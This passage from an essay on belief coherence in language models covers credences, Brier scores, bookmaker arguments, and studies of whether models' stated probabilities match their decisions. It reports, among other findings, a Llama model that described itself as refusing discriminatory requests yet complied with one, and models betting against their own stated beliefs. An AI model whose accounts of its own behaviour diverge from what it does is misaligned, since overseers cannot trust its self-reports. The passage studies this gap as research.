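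They require coherence partly because it lets an interpreter see the model as having roughly one view of the world, and that reason fits this measure. If a model believed that seven is larger than two but not that two is at most seven, nobody could say what it thought about the two numbers. The assistant's beliefs don't cause this difficulty, because they all fit a single set of probabilities.

### Coherence without truth

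Herrmann and Levinstein do not think that coherence is enough to identify beliefs. A representation could mark sentences as true when they hold in an imaginary world where Sydney is the capital of Australia. It would be consistent, but an interpreter would learn little from it about what the model believes about the real world. In their earlier tests with negated sentences, a 2022 method that searched for beliefs mainly by their coherence was also unreliable.

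Credences have the same problem. The forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by 150 percent was coherent. A model that assigns 0.5 to every claim about cities and to its negation also passes any coherence test on such pairs, but it gives the user no information about cities. Models therefore need to be accurate as well as coherent.

### Coherence for limited reasoners

Coherence may also be too demanding. It requires credence 1 in anything that is true in every possible case, including every truth of arithmetic. The number 2^61 − 1 is prime, so someone only 70 percent sure of this is incoherent, even if she has had no chance to work it out.

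Checking a large set of credences for coherence is also difficult. 500 independent claims can be true or false in 2^500 combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts often exist, but no known method works quickly for every set of logically related claims. Checking outright beliefs for consistency is hard for the same reason, so replacing coherence with consistency would not make checking easier for a limited reasoner.

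Julia Staffel argues that people who can't be fully coherent still do better by getting closer to it. The earlier credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.6 in no rain illustrate this. The nearest coherent pair is 0.65 and 0.35, and the pair halfway there is 0.775 and 0.475:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Guaranteed loss on two $1 tickets | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
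| 0.9 and 0.6 | 50 cents | 0.370 | 0.970 |
| 0.775 and 0.475 | 25 cents | 0.276 | 0.876 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

Going halfway halves the guaranteed loss and achieves three-quarters of the improvement in accuracy, whether or not it rains. But the direction matters, because credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are fully coherent yet score 1.62 if it does not rain, much worse than the original pair.

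A limited reasoner could also check only small groups of claims. Dragonevskiy defines degrees of coherence by how many related claims a bookmaker may bet on at once. With a fixed limit, the check is manageable even for a large set of claims, but it can miss a conflict in a group larger than the limit. Suppose exactly one of three suspects is guilty and a model has credence 0.5 in the guilt of each. Any two of these credences are coherent, since they sum to 1. Together, the three sum to 1.5, so a bookmaker who may bet on all three can guarantee a profit.

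### Whether stated beliefs predict decisions

A model could state coherent probabilities and then ignore them when it acts. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found that models on a betting market often did not even bet in the direction of their own beliefs. This also held for strong models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task. Models also updated their beliefs poorly. The probabilities they gave after seeing new evidence differed on average by up to 30 percent from those that followed from their earlier probabilities.

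In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probability includes all of the model's information relevant to its decision. Suppose a doctor gives several patients a 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them with it. If 30 percent reflects everything she knows, the patients she diagnoses should be no more likely to have the disease than the others. If they are more likely to have it, she used information in her diagnoses that her stated probability leaves out.

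The researchers asked four models for probabilities and, in separate conversations, for decisions about heart disease, diabetes, and feverish or crying children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and condition, the decisions contained information beyond the probabilities, though often only a little. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of GPT-5. For two of these last three models, the uncertainty range included zero.

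Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's overall probability of illness matched the average of its probabilities for subgroups of patients. The models were usually much less coherent than a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and those that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this test. Credal coherence therefore cannot replace the standard that Herrmann and Levinstein call use.

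Newer models may act on their stated beliefs more reliably. Smolin and Wilder gave models equivalent instructions in three forms. They told a model to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to act if it would accept a bet that won two points or lost one. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability. This difference largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which they report the comparison in detail.

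They also found that a model's beliefs can depend on how it starts to reason. They had two models begin reasoning about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each beginning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the beginnings. One could conclude that each conversation has its own beliefs, so a conflict between two conversations is more like a disagreement between two people with the same education. This might excuse the inconsistency, but a visitor who asked about the museum twice could still get conflicting answers.

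### When agreement with oneself hides mistakes

Many systems have a model check its own work, which can make models that agree with themselves seem preferable. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured this agreement in ten models. Each model produced something meant to have a certain property, then judged in a separate request whether the result had it. Gemini 2.5, for example, listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and then denied that the line had all of them.

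The researchers compared these scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed in an earlier study. Models with higher self-agreement also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. However, the comparison covered only ten models and did not show that self-agreement causes mistakes. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes about it.

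The relationship also became much weaker when the researchers left out one test, which measures whether a model approves of its own answer when the reasoning behind it is incomplete. A model that approves of almost everything it writes would score well on this test but miss its own omissions. This kind of agreement is different from logical consistency, because a model can consistently believe that its earlier answer was wrong. An author rereading her book for errors needs to be able to conclude that something she wrote was wrong.

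### Training models to be coherent

Developers can reward a model for agreement between what it says in different situations, but they have to decide which of the conflicting responses should change. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) compared a model's descriptions of its behaviour with what it did. Before training, a Llama model said it would refuse requests that encouraged discrimination, but then complied with one. The researchers could remove the conflict by training the model either to refuse or to say that it would comply.

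Changing the descriptions made them more informative, and another model that used them to predict refusals was right 92 percent of the time, up from 36 percent. Changing the behaviour reduced failures on a test of harmful requests from 15 to 0.5 percent, without causing many more refusals of harmless ones. Each method changed either the descriptions or the behaviour and kept the other fixed. If training can change everything at once, a model may become consistent in a trivial way. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) warns that a video model rewarded only for agreement can learn to mark nothing in every image, which is consistent but wrong.

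Dragonevskiy found a similar problem when training a small Qwen model for credal coherence. He penalised it by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee from its credences in a claim and its negation, or in the same claim worded in two ways. On claims it had not seen in training, the typical profit from negations fell to 0.3 cents per dollar of stake, compared with 33 cents for models trained only to answer factual questions. But two of the four training runs made the model more coherent and less accurate. Some credences had moved to 0.5, while others were extreme and coherent but bore little relation to the facts.

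He then added a penalty for credences that were far from the truth on claims with known answers. Across ten runs, the profit from negations fell to 0.15 cents, compared with 28 cents without either penalty. Accuracy on facts was 85 percent, compared with 83 percent for models trained without the penalties, and eight of the ten runs were stable. The inaccuracy penalty alone reduced the conflict between claims and their negations, but not between two wordings of the same claim.

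These results come from one researcher's experiments on small models, and one of four runs on a larger model still collapsed. He found that the larger model had looked almost coherent before any training, largely because it was nearly certain of almost everything. A low incoherence score can therefore be a sign of overconfidence.

Dragonevskiy also tried correcting a model's credences after it had answered, by replacing them with the nearest coherent ones. The share of credences on the right side of 0.5 rose from 53 to 61 percent on claims and their negations, but the share fell from 50 to 47 percent on pairs of paraphrases. This is consistent with the theorem that the nearest coherent credences are closer to the truth. Suppose a claim is true and a model has credence 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in the other. Replacing both with 0.45 improves the Brier score from 0.65 to 0.605, but a user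 who reads anything above 0.5 as "yes" gets two wrong answers instead of one.
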